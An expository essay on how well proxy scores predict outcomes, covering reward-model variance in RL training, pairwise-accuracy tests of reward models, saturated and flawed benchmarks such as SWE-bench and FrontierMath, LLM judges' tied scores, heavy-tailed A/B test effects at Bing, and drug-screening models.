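Even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low reward variance, which is the variance of the scores given to the policy's own answers to a prompt. This variance equals half the average squared score gap between two such answers. Pairwise accuracy depends only on which answer in each pair scores higher, so it does not measure the variance.

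If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, M(y) − V is close to zero for each of them and the logits barely move. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is at least of order v^(−1/3), where v is the variance at the start. If v is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also show that low variance makes the higher derivatives small, so the gradient starts small and can't grow quickly later.

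They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks at most 2/n of pairs correctly, where n is the number of possible outputs. A reward model that puts the best output first and reverses the order of all the others has exactly this accuracy, which is 0.2% for 1,000 outputs. It can still be a good training reward, because training only has to find the best output.

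Multiplying every score by 10 raises the variance a hundredfold without adding any information, so researchers usually put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A common scale doesn't help if a reward model separates the answers to some prompts well but gives nearly equal scores to the answers to others, as can happen when a bounded scale compresses the scores. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one language model may give another's answers scores that are too close together. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that a proxy with higher variance could give better results than the true reward.

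High variance at the start doesn't guarantee fast training, though. In the three-answer example, the starting variance is 0.82 with the true values and 0.19 with the mediocre answer underrated, yet training is far slower in the end with the true values. The variance with the true values falls to about 0.01 by time 100, when the model gives the mediocre answer almost every time.

### How well accuracy predicts the result of training

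In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues tested how well pairwise accuracy predicts what is lost by optimizing an imperfect reward. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true objective and the other nine as proxies. For each of the 90 combinations, they compared the gain in the true objective from optimizing the proxy with the gain from optimizing the true objective directly.

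The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak because reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different losses. Even these correlations probably overstate how well accuracy predicts the result, because the ten reward models differed mainly in how much label noise they had learned from, while reward models from different developers differ in many other ways.

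They also calculated how pairwise accuracy would relate to reliability if the errors were independent normal noise. Sheppard's formula gives the same relation directly. An accuracy of a corresponds to a reliability of cos²(πa), so 80% accuracy means a reliability of 0.65. Some of the best-of-n results didn't fit this relation. With one choice of true objective, the true score hardly fell as selection got stronger. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. As in OpenAI's experiments, independent normal noise can't explain the fall.

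Scoring more responses per prompt made the test slightly more informative. With two responses, accuracy had a correlation of about 0.64 with the result for both best-of-n and PPO. With five, this rose to 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.67 for PPO, and the best alternative statistic reached 0.68 and 0.69. For a fixed total number of responses, having more per prompt was generally better than having more prompts. For a fixed number of human comparisons, more responses still helped with best-of-n, though the benefit soon diminished. They made no significant difference with PPO.

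### A version of accuracy that ignores harmless errors

Shang and colleagues used their theory to design a better test, called harm-aware accuracy. It does not penalize a ranking mistake if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average for that prompt. They estimate this average from ten sampled answers.

They trained four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as the true objective. The table gives the Spearman correlation, calculated from their results, between each kind of accuracy and the gain in true reward.

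| Language model | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.11 | about 0.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The improvement is real for the two Llama models but almost absent for the others. For Qwen, the two measures are nearly identical because hardly any of the misranked answers scored below the model's own average. Even a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in rank, and with 13 reward models it could easily be due to chance. Also giving less weight to improbable answers didn't help consistently. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark with different prompts, was a much worse guide than accuracy on the training prompts.

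Training results can differ greatly from what these figures suggest, as they did for the reward model InternLM2 1.8B. Its ordinary accuracy was 83%, the sixth highest of the 13. When Shang and colleagues trained OLMo with it, the true reward rose more than with any other reward model. When they trained Llama 3.2 1B with it, the true reward fell by 1.9, while the other twelve reward models all raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. An AI judge preferred the trained Llama model's answers to the original's in fewer than 1% of comparisons. The harm-aware accuracy for this combination was 85%, which did not indicate a problem.

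### Results from a personalized benchmark

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report more optimistic conclusions in *Personalized RewardBench*. Their benchmark has 2,830 questions, each with one answer that meets a particular user's stated needs and one that is good in general but ignores those needs. To check whether accuracy on the benchmark predicts later results, they used six reward models to improve a small Qwen model, by best-of-16 and by PPO. A larger model then judged how well the answers met each user's needs. The untrained model's average score was 0.14.

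| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Score with best-of-16 | Score with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The results from Ma and colleagues only weakly support their claim that accuracy on their benchmark is "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. They compared six reward models using best-of-n and PPO. The most accurate one came first with both methods, but the least accurate, which was only slightly better than a coin toss, came a close second with both. The Spearman correlations were 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. These are higher than the correlations for two earlier personalized benchmarks, but with six reward models, a correlation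 has to reach almost 0.9 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The narrow confidence intervals they give for each reward model's accuracy don't reduce this uncertainty.

The table also shows that all six reward models improved the answers when Ma and colleagues used them to choose among 16 candidates. But training with two of the six made the model worse than it had been at the start.

### For a single choice, the order still counts

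Defenders of ranking accuracy can accept nearly all of this and reply that it applies only to training. Picking one of several existing answers doesn't change the probability of any answer, so the policy can't get stuck on a mediocre one. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so reward variance doesn't matter either, provided there are no ties.

An error that helps in training can therefore be harmful in selection. Suppose we draw ten answers from the same three as before and keep the one with the highest score. If we score them by their true values, the answer we keep is worth 0.88 on average. If the proxy scores the mediocre answer the same as the bad one, and we break ties at random, the average falls to 0.37. The best answer appears among the ten only 40% of the time, and otherwise we are choosing at random between mediocre and bad answers.

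Wen and colleagues' results fit this reply, since accuracy predicted best-of-n outcomes better than PPO outcomes. Ma and colleagues found the opposite, but they tested only six reward models, so their result is weak evidence.

Even for a single choice, some pairs matter more than others, because misranking two answers that nobody would pick doesn't change the choice. Wen and colleagues compared tests made from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results best when the better answer in each pair came from the middle of the true ranking and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, it predicted results best when each pair had a top answer and a middling one. Wen and colleagues think this is because PPO optimizes harder, so more of the trained model's answers come from the top of the ranking.

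## Scores bunched near the top or bottom of the scale

A proxy can rank a wide range of candidates well but fail to rank the top ones, even if its errors have light tails and nobody has optimized against it. The top candidates differ less from one another than candidates across the whole range do, and their scores are even closer together if the scale has a maximum.

### Selection narrows the spread

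Suppose M and G are jointly normal with correlation r, and we keep only the high scorers. Let u be the standard deviation of M among the candidates we keep, divided by its standard deviation in the whole field. Measure M and G in standard deviations of the whole field. Selecting on M doesn't change how G depends on it, so the average of G still rises by r per unit of M, with a variance of 1 − r² around that average. In the group we keep, M has variance u², the covariance of M and G is ru², and G has variance r²u² + 1 − r². Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation in that group:

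ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²).

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. The table shows it for a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 in the whole field. The last column uses Sheppard's formula, which is only approximate here because the scores of a selected group are skewed.

| Candidates kept | u | Correlation | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.90 | 86% |
| Top 10% | 0.41 | 0.65 | 72% |
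| Top 1% | 0.31 | 0.54 | 68% |
| Top 1 in 200,000 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 62% |

An exponential distribution is closer to the real shape of the scores in the last row, and it gives 61% instead of 62%. Large score gaps have become less common, but the proxy itself hasn't become worse.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a similar drop for a language model that judged answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. Across 5,000 prompts with four answers each, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help to choose among four answers to one prompt. Picking the answer the judge scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would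 have given.

### Differences shrink near the maximum

Many proxies are percentages or ratings with a maximum value. If a model answers a test item correctly with probability p, we can measure its ability by the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). One more unit of log-odds raises p by 0.23 if p starts at 0.5, but only by 0.006 if it starts at 0.99. In general, a small improvement d in log-odds raises p by about d·p(1 − p).

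Random noise also shrinks near the maximum, but more slowly. On a test with n independent items, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). The ratio of a small true difference to the noise is therefore proportional to √(p(1 − p)), and at p = 0.99 it is a fifth of its value at p = 0.5. Compensating for that would take 25 times as many items.

On a 500-item test, models with error rates of 40% and 20% differ by 7 standard errors of the difference. Models with error rates of 2% and 1% differ by only 1.3, although the better model again makes half as many errors. The better model would still come first about nine times out of ten, but leading models often differ by much less than a factor of two. A model that makes a tenth fewer errors than its rival comes first 79% of the time if the rival's error rate is 20%, and 56% of the time if it is 1%.

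Coarse ratings have the same problem. Hu, Ahn and Jasin (2026), in *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes*, study a company that asks customers to rate products and then selects the best few. In their model, a customer likes a product if its average value plus the customer's own normally distributed deviation exceeds a threshold. When the product's value is d above the threshold, the information in one like-or-dislike answer is

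φ(d)²/(Φ(d)(1 − Φ(d))),

where φ is the standard normal density. An exact report of the customer's opinion would count as 1. A like or dislike is worth 0.64 if the product is at the threshold, 0.13 if it is two standard deviations above and 0.015 if it is three above, where nearly everyone likes it.

Hu and colleagues conclude that we should measure the information in a rating at the cutoff between selected and rejected products. Estimates made this way came within about 7% of the loss from wrong selections, while estimates that averaged the information over all possible product values could be off by about half. A scale that works well for average products can therefore work poorly for picking the top five.

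### Faulty items

More items reduce random noise, but only if the items are sound. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code to solve a problem, and hidden tests determine whether it passes.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited the 138 problems that o3, an earlier model, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least 59.4%, or about 82, had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. One problem's tests required a function named get_annotation, but that name does not appear in the problem description. Other tests checked for features missing from the description.

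If no model can pass those 82 problems fairly, the highest fair score is about 84%. The best reported score had already risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Flaws that block every model don't change the models' order, but some models may pass flawed problems because they have memorized the original solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible, and in one case it cited release notes for the relevant software in its reasoning. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks.

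If two models both score 80.9%, one that passes none of the 82 flawed problems solves 97% of the sound ones, while one that passes 31 flawed problems solves only 89%. Closer to the maximum, a few flawed problems are enough to reverse the order. A model that fails 1% of the 418 sound problems is only about four problems ahead of one that fails 2%, so the weaker model takes the lead if it passes five more flawed problems than the stronger one, and running both models again won't reveal the mistake.

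As models improve, a growing share of their recorded failures comes from faults in the test. If 2% of items reject every correct answer and a model solves 99% of the rest, two thirds of its failures are on faulty items. Epoch AI's benchmark page *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed."

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an AI-assisted review classed 200 tasks as broken, and engineers classed 249 as broken. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks flagged by an automatic filter, so they may have missed faults elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the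 whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That category is narrower, because broken tasks also include those that are too easy to pass.

Some tests in SWE-bench Pro reject correct solutions, while others check so little that incomplete ones pass. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes out of 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, at least 105 were. Some of those solutions may have been correct, but we can't tell how many from the score alone.

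Expert review can miss most of the errors in very hard problems. Epoch AI, a research organization, has mathematicians write and check the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark. After second reviews of a random sample, it estimated that about 1 problem in 20 had an error that needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June it released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, 41 of them private, so each one is worth 2.4 percentage points of a score on the private problems.

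### When every candidate fails

An item that every candidate fails or every candidate passes gives no information about their order. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected research-level mathematics questions, more than half of which were too hard for every model tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Only the remaining questions could help rank those models.

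The problem also affects developers who use small models to choose training data for a large one. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested how well this works on 30 benchmarks, using models trained on 25 datasets. They measured decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that the small and large models ranked in the same order. They define signal as the difference between the highest and lowest scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by the average.

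The ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy across benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it. But one very weak model can make the signal large even when the top models have almost equal scores. Someone choosing among the top models should therefore calculate the ratio for those models alone.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models with 150 million parameters ranked 46% of dataset pairs in the same order as models with a billion parameters, which is no better than chance. Heineman and colleagues then replaced the share of correct answers with bits per byte, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length. This measure falls as that probability rises, so it can show progress even in a model that never produces the correct answer.

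Decision accuracy rose to 77% on GSM8K, and from 68% to 95% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The signal-to-noise ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP. But decision accuracy, by definition, uses the same measure for the small and large models, so the result shows that bits per byte ranks models similarly at both sizes, not that a model with a better bits-per-byte score will solve more problems.

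### Judges that give most answers the same few scores

Developers often use a language model as a judge, asking it to rate answers from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such judges on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Two of the judges gave even the rejected answers average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10.

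On the 5-point scale, the judge Llama 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs, scored it lower in 7.4%, and gave both answers the same score in 42.5%. InternLM2.5 20B gave equal scores in 69% of pairs. GPT-4 supplied the preferences, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

A finer scale reduces ties but doesn't necessarily improve the order. Averaged over the 12 judges, ties fell from 53% on the 5-point scale to 36% on the 10-point scale. With ties broken at random, average pairwise accuracy rose only from 60.4% to 61.0%. Llama 70B improved from 71% to 75%, but InternLM stayed at 51% even though its ties fell by half, because its extra distinctions were right only about half the time.

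Some judges give high scores less often than human raters do. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), 25.4% of human ratings for six writing traits, such as grammar and cohesion, were at levels 4–5. None of the five judges from the Jev system gave those levels in more than 9.3% of its ratings for any trait. Two human raters were within one level of each other 98% of the time, while one of the Jev judges was within one level of the label 64% of the time.

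*JudgeSense* (2026) offers some evidence that judges use more than one or two scores. When 25 judges rated coherence on a five-point scale, 13 used all five scores and 12 used four. But a judge that occasionally uses every score can still give most good answers a 4, so the number of ties among the answers you need to compare is more informative than the number of scores used.

### How much the remedies help

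Harder items help most when models answer nearly everything correctly. Twenty items that models solve half the time are as useful for detecting a small difference in log-odds as 500 items that they solve 99% of the time. This assumes that the harder items measure the same ability, but the audits suggest that hard items are often faulty.

Removing poor items can also help. Heineman and colleagues used signal-to-noise ratio to choose 16 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and found that these gave a decision accuracy 2.6 percentage points higher than the full test. They suggest that a low ratio may indicate faulty items. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, though, because about 7 would be expected by chance.

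Another remedy is to compare two models item by item, which leaves out the items that both pass or both fail. Suppose the models make 5 and 10 errors on the same 500 items. If they never fail the same item, the difference is still 1.3 standard errors. If the better model's 5 errors are all among the other's 10, the difference rises to 2.2 standard errors. Even then, the models disagree on only 5 items, and if they were equally good, one of them would get all 5 right one time in 16. If those 5 items are faulty, the comparison is wrong regardless of how the models' errors overlap.

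If the judge is a language model, you can show it both answers at once and ask which is better. Landesberg found that this raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2% when choosing between two answers. Separate ratings had left much room to improve, with ties in 67% of pairs in the larger test with four answers per prompt. But a judge that overrates confident answers may still pick the confident one when it sees both.

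Repeated scoring averages out noise that changes from one rating to the next. In tests by Girrbach and colleagues, the most consistent judges gave their most common score in 70–80% of repeated ratings of the same answer, and some others in only 40–50%. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the judge makes every time. For example, if the true values have variance 1, the judge's repeatable errors have variance 0.5, and the fresh noise in each rating has variance 0.5, with all three normal and independent, then pairwise accuracy is 75% with one rating per answer and 79% with the average of four. It can't exceed about 80%, however many ratings are averaged.

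If the number of repeats is limited, it makes sense to concentrate them on candidates near the cutoff. Hu and colleagues did this with real film ratings and reduced the loss from wrong selections by 6–25% compared with spreading the same number of ratings evenly.

Converting a percentage to log-odds after the test adds no information. The difference between 98% and 99% grows to 0.70 units, but its standard error grows to 0.55, so the difference is still only 1.3 standard errors. The judge's probabilities for each rating are more useful than a single whole-number rating. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 70% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 5, and another a 70% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 3. The most likely rating is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.3 and 3.7. *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends using the average because choosing the most likely rating discards information. Repeated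 ratings would eventually give the same average, but telling 4.3 from 4.2 by two standard errors would take about 150 ratings of each answer.

In tests by Girrbach and colleagues, this average raised pairwise accuracy from 76% to 80% for Llama 70B and from 78% to 82% for Selene 70B, a model trained as a judge, but lowered it from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B. The researchers also asked judges whether an answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score, but most of these scores were bunched near 0 or 1. Converting them to log-odds would spread them out without changing their order.

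Correcting a repeatable error requires a different kind of evidence. Son and colleagues had four judge models rate solutions to research-level mathematics questions, calling each model 64 times. Each question had four correct and five incorrect solutions from language models, so a random pick would be correct 44% of the time. The judges' top choice was correct for 61–72% of the questions. They then gave a model each solution as a worked example and measured how often it solved related questions with known answers. With GPT-OSS-120B, the solution that helped most was correct 76% of the time, compared with 67% for the top choice when the same model acted as a judge.

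## When a few candidates carry most of the improvement

Confusing the best candidates with each other loses little value when they are almost equally good, but much more when one is far better than the rest. Suppose there are 100 candidates, one worth 50 and the other 99 spread evenly between 0 and 1. A proxy orders those 99 perfectly but ranks the best candidate 50th. It misorders only the 49 pairs that match the best candidate with one ranked above it, so 4,901 of the 4,950 pairs (99%) are in the right order, and the Spearman correlation is 0.985. But the top-ranked candidate is worth only 1, so anyone who picks it loses 98% of the available value, and even someone who keeps the top 49 misses the best candidate.

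Another proxy might put the best candidate first and order the rest at random. It would get only about 51% of pairs right, but selecting its top candidate would lose none of the improvement. Pairwise accuracy counts every pair equally, and the best candidate appears in only 99 pairs, or 2% of the total. In a random sample of 200 pairs, the first proxy would make about two mistakes, which would look like ordinary noise.

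In 2012 an employee at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested a new way to display ad headlines, according to a 2017 Harvard Business Review article that appears in GoodUI's *6 Tests By*. Program managers gave it a low priority among hundreds of proposals, so nobody worked on it for more than six months. Then an engineer tried it, and within hours revenue was high enough to set off an alert for results that look too good to be true. The result held up when Bing repeated the test over several months.

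### How uneven the improvements are at Bing

Bing evaluates most changes with A/B tests, in which a random group of users gets the new version and another group keeps the old one. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues used these tests in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020) to study how a company should divide its users among ideas. Their preliminary version, *A/B Testing* (2018), describes 1,466 tests with an average of 19 million users each. The main measure was the success rate, the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for.

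Most changes had almost no effect. The middle half of the measured effects spanned only 0.036 percent, while the standard deviation of all the effects was 0.063 percent. In a normal distribution, that span would be wider than the standard deviation. The largest measured improvement was 1.5 percent, about 24 standard deviations above the average. People who run these tests value a 1 percent improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars.

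Measured effects include noise, so Azevedo and colleagues fitted a model in which each measurement is a true effect plus a normal error of known size. They gave the true effects a Student-t distribution, so the chance of an effect larger than x falls roughly as x^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail. For the success rate, they estimated α at 1.15, which implies infinite variance. They also estimated that the average idea was slightly harmful.

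The top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's historical gains, according to a later version of the paper quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter post. If true effects were normally distributed around zero, the top 2% would produce only about 12%.

The tests behind these figures cover a mature product, and Azevedo and colleagues warn against extrapolating to newer products or to areas such as anti-poverty programmes. The success rate is also a proxy, and Bing's engineers care more about long-run engagement. The estimates of α for engagement were about 4, which implies a much lighter tail, but they are weak because nearly all the variation in the long-run measurements could be noise. We don't know whether the few ideas that dominate the gains in the success rate also dominate the gains in engagement.

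### Many small tests or a few large ones

Heavy-tailed improvements change how much data each idea deserves. Azevedo and colleagues explain this with a rough calculation. If we test an idea on n users, the noise in the result is proportional to 1/√n. Suppose we adopt only ideas whose measured effect is several times as large as the noise. We will then find almost every idea whose true effect exceeds some multiple of 1/√n. Call this limit c. The density of true effects falls as x^(−α−1), so the average gain per idea is proportional to

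∫ x · x^(−α−1) dx from c to infinity, which is proportional to c^(−(α−1)), or n^((α−1)/2).

If we divide N users equally among k ideas, each test has N/k users and the total gain is proportional to

k · (N/k)^((α−1)/2), which grows with k as k^((3−α)/2).

More and smaller tests are better if α is below 3, and fewer and larger ones are better if it is above 3. With α at 1.15, running twice as many tests with half as many users each raises the total gain by about 90%. If α were 5, it would halve the total gain. Even a noisy test will detect the huge improvements when there are a few of them. But when improvements are small and similar, a small test can hardly ever justify a change of plan, so it is better to choose a few ideas and test them thoroughly.

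This calculation is accurate only for small tests, but the fitted model gave a similar answer for Bing. Azevedo and colleagues calculated that running 20% more tests with the same total number of users would increase the gains from testing by 18.49%, or 17.05% in the later version. This is an increase in what Bing gains from its testing, although the newsletter post describes it as a 17% improvement in conversion, the share of visitors who become customers. Tests with 1 to 5 million users would provide a large part of the value of a test with 20 million, because most of the extra data only helps to decide about ideas with effects close to zero, where mistakes do little harm.

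The calculation assumes that the additional ideas are as good as the existing ones. Bing could get enough additional ideas by testing ideas without filtering them first. If the filter works, the ideas it rejects are worse than average and the gain will be smaller. Azevedo and colleagues think it works poorly, because people at Bing and elsewhere have found it very hard to predict which ideas will succeed. The delay to the headline change is consistent with this, though it is only one case.

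### What a high score means when true values are heavy-tailed

With a normal prior, the best estimate of a candidate's true value shrinks every score towards the average by the same factor. Heavy-tailed true values require a different rule, and we can derive it without knowing their exact distribution.

Let the error be normal with variance σ² and independent of the true value G, and let f be the density of the scores. To get f(m), we average the normal density of a score m over all possible true values g. Differentiating with respect to m multiplies the contribution of each g by (g − m)/σ². Dividing the result by f(m) gives the average of (g − m)/σ² among candidates that score m, so

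average true value at score m = m + σ² · f′(m)/f(m).

This is Tweedie's formula. If the scores are normal with mean 0 and variance s², then f′(m)/f(m) is −m/s², and the correction grows in proportion to the score. If the scores have a power-law tail, f(m) falls as m^(−α−1), so f′(m)/f(m) is about −(α+1)/m, and the correction shrinks as the score rises.

In all three cases in the table, the true values and the errors are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so the reliability is 0.5. The heavy-tailed distribution is a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to have variance 1.

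| Proxy score | Average true value, both normal | Average true value, heavy-tailed true values and normal errors | Average true value, both heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.66 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 5.23 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.58 | 5.0 |

With heavy-tailed true values and normal errors, a score of 1 should be discounted by two thirds to estimate the true value, but a score of 10 by only 4%. Most candidates are mediocre, so a modest score is probably luck. But a normal error almost never reaches 6, so a candidate that scores 6 has a 98% chance of being worth more than 3. In the other two cases, that chance is exactly 50%.

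The last column contains the same averages as the first because the true value and the error have the same distribution, so each contributes half of the score on average. But a candidate that scores 10 probably has a true value between 4 and 6 if both are normal, whereas if both are heavy-tailed, its true value is probably either about 10 or about 0. If the error has the heavier tail, most of the highest scores belong to candidates with ordinary true values.

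*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019), a practical guide, applies the method to figures close to Bing's. For a test with about 20 million users, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0224 percent. When the measured improvement is 0.054 percent, the true improvement is then only 0.010 percent on average, but when the measured improvement is 0.081 percent, the true average is 0.050 percent. Someone who assumed a normal distribution with the same overall variance would shrink both measurements by about 60%, to 0.021 and 0.031 percent, overestimating the smaller improvement by a factor of two and underestimating the larger by more than a third.

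These estimates can also be used to decide when to adopt a change. If adopting it has no drawbacks, any change with a positive adjusted value is worth having, and Azevedo and colleagues calculate that a measured effect of 0.47 standard errors is enough. If the drawbacks are equivalent to losing 0.01 percent of quality, the measured effect has to be at least 2.39 standard errors. The usual test for statistical significance does not account for these drawbacks.

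### When a fault looks like a breakthrough

The model used for Bing assumes the errors are normal, so it attributes large outliers to true effects. That makes it very sensitive to faulty tests. Azevedo and colleagues describe one fault in which the new version makes clicks easier to detect, so engagement seems to rise even though users are no happier. They warn that a few such faults could make normally distributed effects look heavy-tailed. The model would then barely shrink the false results. They removed every test that showed signs of a problem, which reduces this risk but can't eliminate it.

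It is reasonable to assume normal errors for an average over millions of users, but less safe for small tests. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) used data on how many videos the users of an online platform had published, with 100 users in one group and 1,000 in the other. The usual test statistic should have been approximately normal but clearly wasn't. Tripuraneni, Madeka and colleagues (2021) studied experiments in Amazon's supply chain. In *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Applications to Heavy-Tailed Response Data*, they argue that such heavy-tailed data are common in large trials and that analysts need to cap extreme observations or give them much less weight.

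So the advice to run smaller tests has a limit. As the groups shrink, a few unusual users can produce a very large measured effect, and the error may become about as heavy-tailed as the improvements. A high score then no longer has the advantage shown in the middle column of the table.

A second test is a good way to tell the two apart. If a candidate scored 10 because it is worth 10, it will probably score close to 10 again, while one that was lucky will probably score close to 0. Only a few candidates score that high, so retesting them all takes few extra tests. But retesting won't expose a fault that recurs every time, such as the one with the clicks.

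### Screening drugs with a better test or with more compounds

By the end of the 1990s, a chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year as at the start of the 1980s, and testing a library of compounds became about ten times cheaper after the mid-1990s. Yet the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) suggests that the tests became worse at predicting what works in patients and that this cancelled out the gains in speed.

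In their model, each compound has a screening score and a true clinical value, which are jointly normal with correlation r. A company takes forward only the highest-scoring compounds, and a compound succeeds if its clinical value exceeds a threshold. If the company screens more compounds for every one it takes forward, it can set a stricter cutoff. The table gives the model's results when 1% of all compounds would succeed.

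| Correlation r | Success rate, top 1 in 1,000 taken forward | Success rate, top 1 in 10,000 taken forward | Success rate, top 1 in 1,000 taken forward with r higher by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 91% | 93% |

In all three rows, raising the correlation by 0.1 helps at least slightly more than screening ten times as many compounds. Scannell and Bosley found the same for much of the range they examined. They add that most people in drug discovery would probably consider a 0.1 difference in correlation small, if they could measure it at all, and a tenfold increase in speed large. Extra screening achieves very little when the correlation is low. It helps most when the correlation is high and successes are very rare.

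They also looked at companies that use several tests in a row. Suppose each test passes the top 10%, and the top 10% of compounds would succeed. With one test that has a correlation of 0.9, a company screens 14 compounds for each success it finds. With two tests at 0.7, it screens 33, and with three at 0.6, it screens 70. The tests in each series are also correlated with one another to the same degree. Adding a test can even lower the success rate if its results closely follow those of an earlier test but only weakly predict what happens in patients.

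The model has several assumptions that favour quality over quantity:

- Values are normally distributed. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and report results that were often similar but sometimes different.
- Every success counts equally, so the model gives no extra credit for finding one exceptional drug.
- A company can raise the correlation without changing anything else. In reality, it may not know the correlation and may have no better test available.

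The model shows that a small fall in correlation could have been enough to cause the long decline in drug research. This explanation is a hypothesis, because the model does not show that such a fall took place.

### When to widen the search and when to improve the proxy

Azevedo and colleagues recommend testing more candidates with noisier measurements, while Scannell and Bosley recommend improving the measurement before adding candidates. Their recommendations differ mostly because of the distribution of true values and the kind of error.

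When scores and true values are jointly normal, the top scorer's expected true value is the correlation r times the expected maximum of n normal draws. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises that maximum by 29%, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by a further 19%. Raising r by 0.1 increases the expected true value by 50% if r was 0.2, by 20% if it was 0.5 and by 12.5% if it was 0.8. So it makes sense to improve a weak proxy first. With a strong proxy and few candidates, adding candidates may help more, especially if they are easy to produce.

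Heavy-tailed true values strengthen the case for a wider search. If the tail follows a power law, the best of ten times as many candidates is typically 10^(1/α) times as good, which is 2.2 times if α is 3 and 7.4 times if α is 1.15. The largest normally distributed error still grows by only the same 19% or 29% as before. The best candidate therefore stands out more as the search widens, and it can be found even with a fairly noisy proxy.

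But this works only if the proxy can detect what makes the best candidate good. With the proxy that ranked a candidate worth 50 in 50th place, adding more candidates would create more chances to miss the best one. If testing candidates directly takes little effort, it is better to rely less on the proxy and test some low-ranked candidates too. Something like this eventually happened with Bing's headlines.

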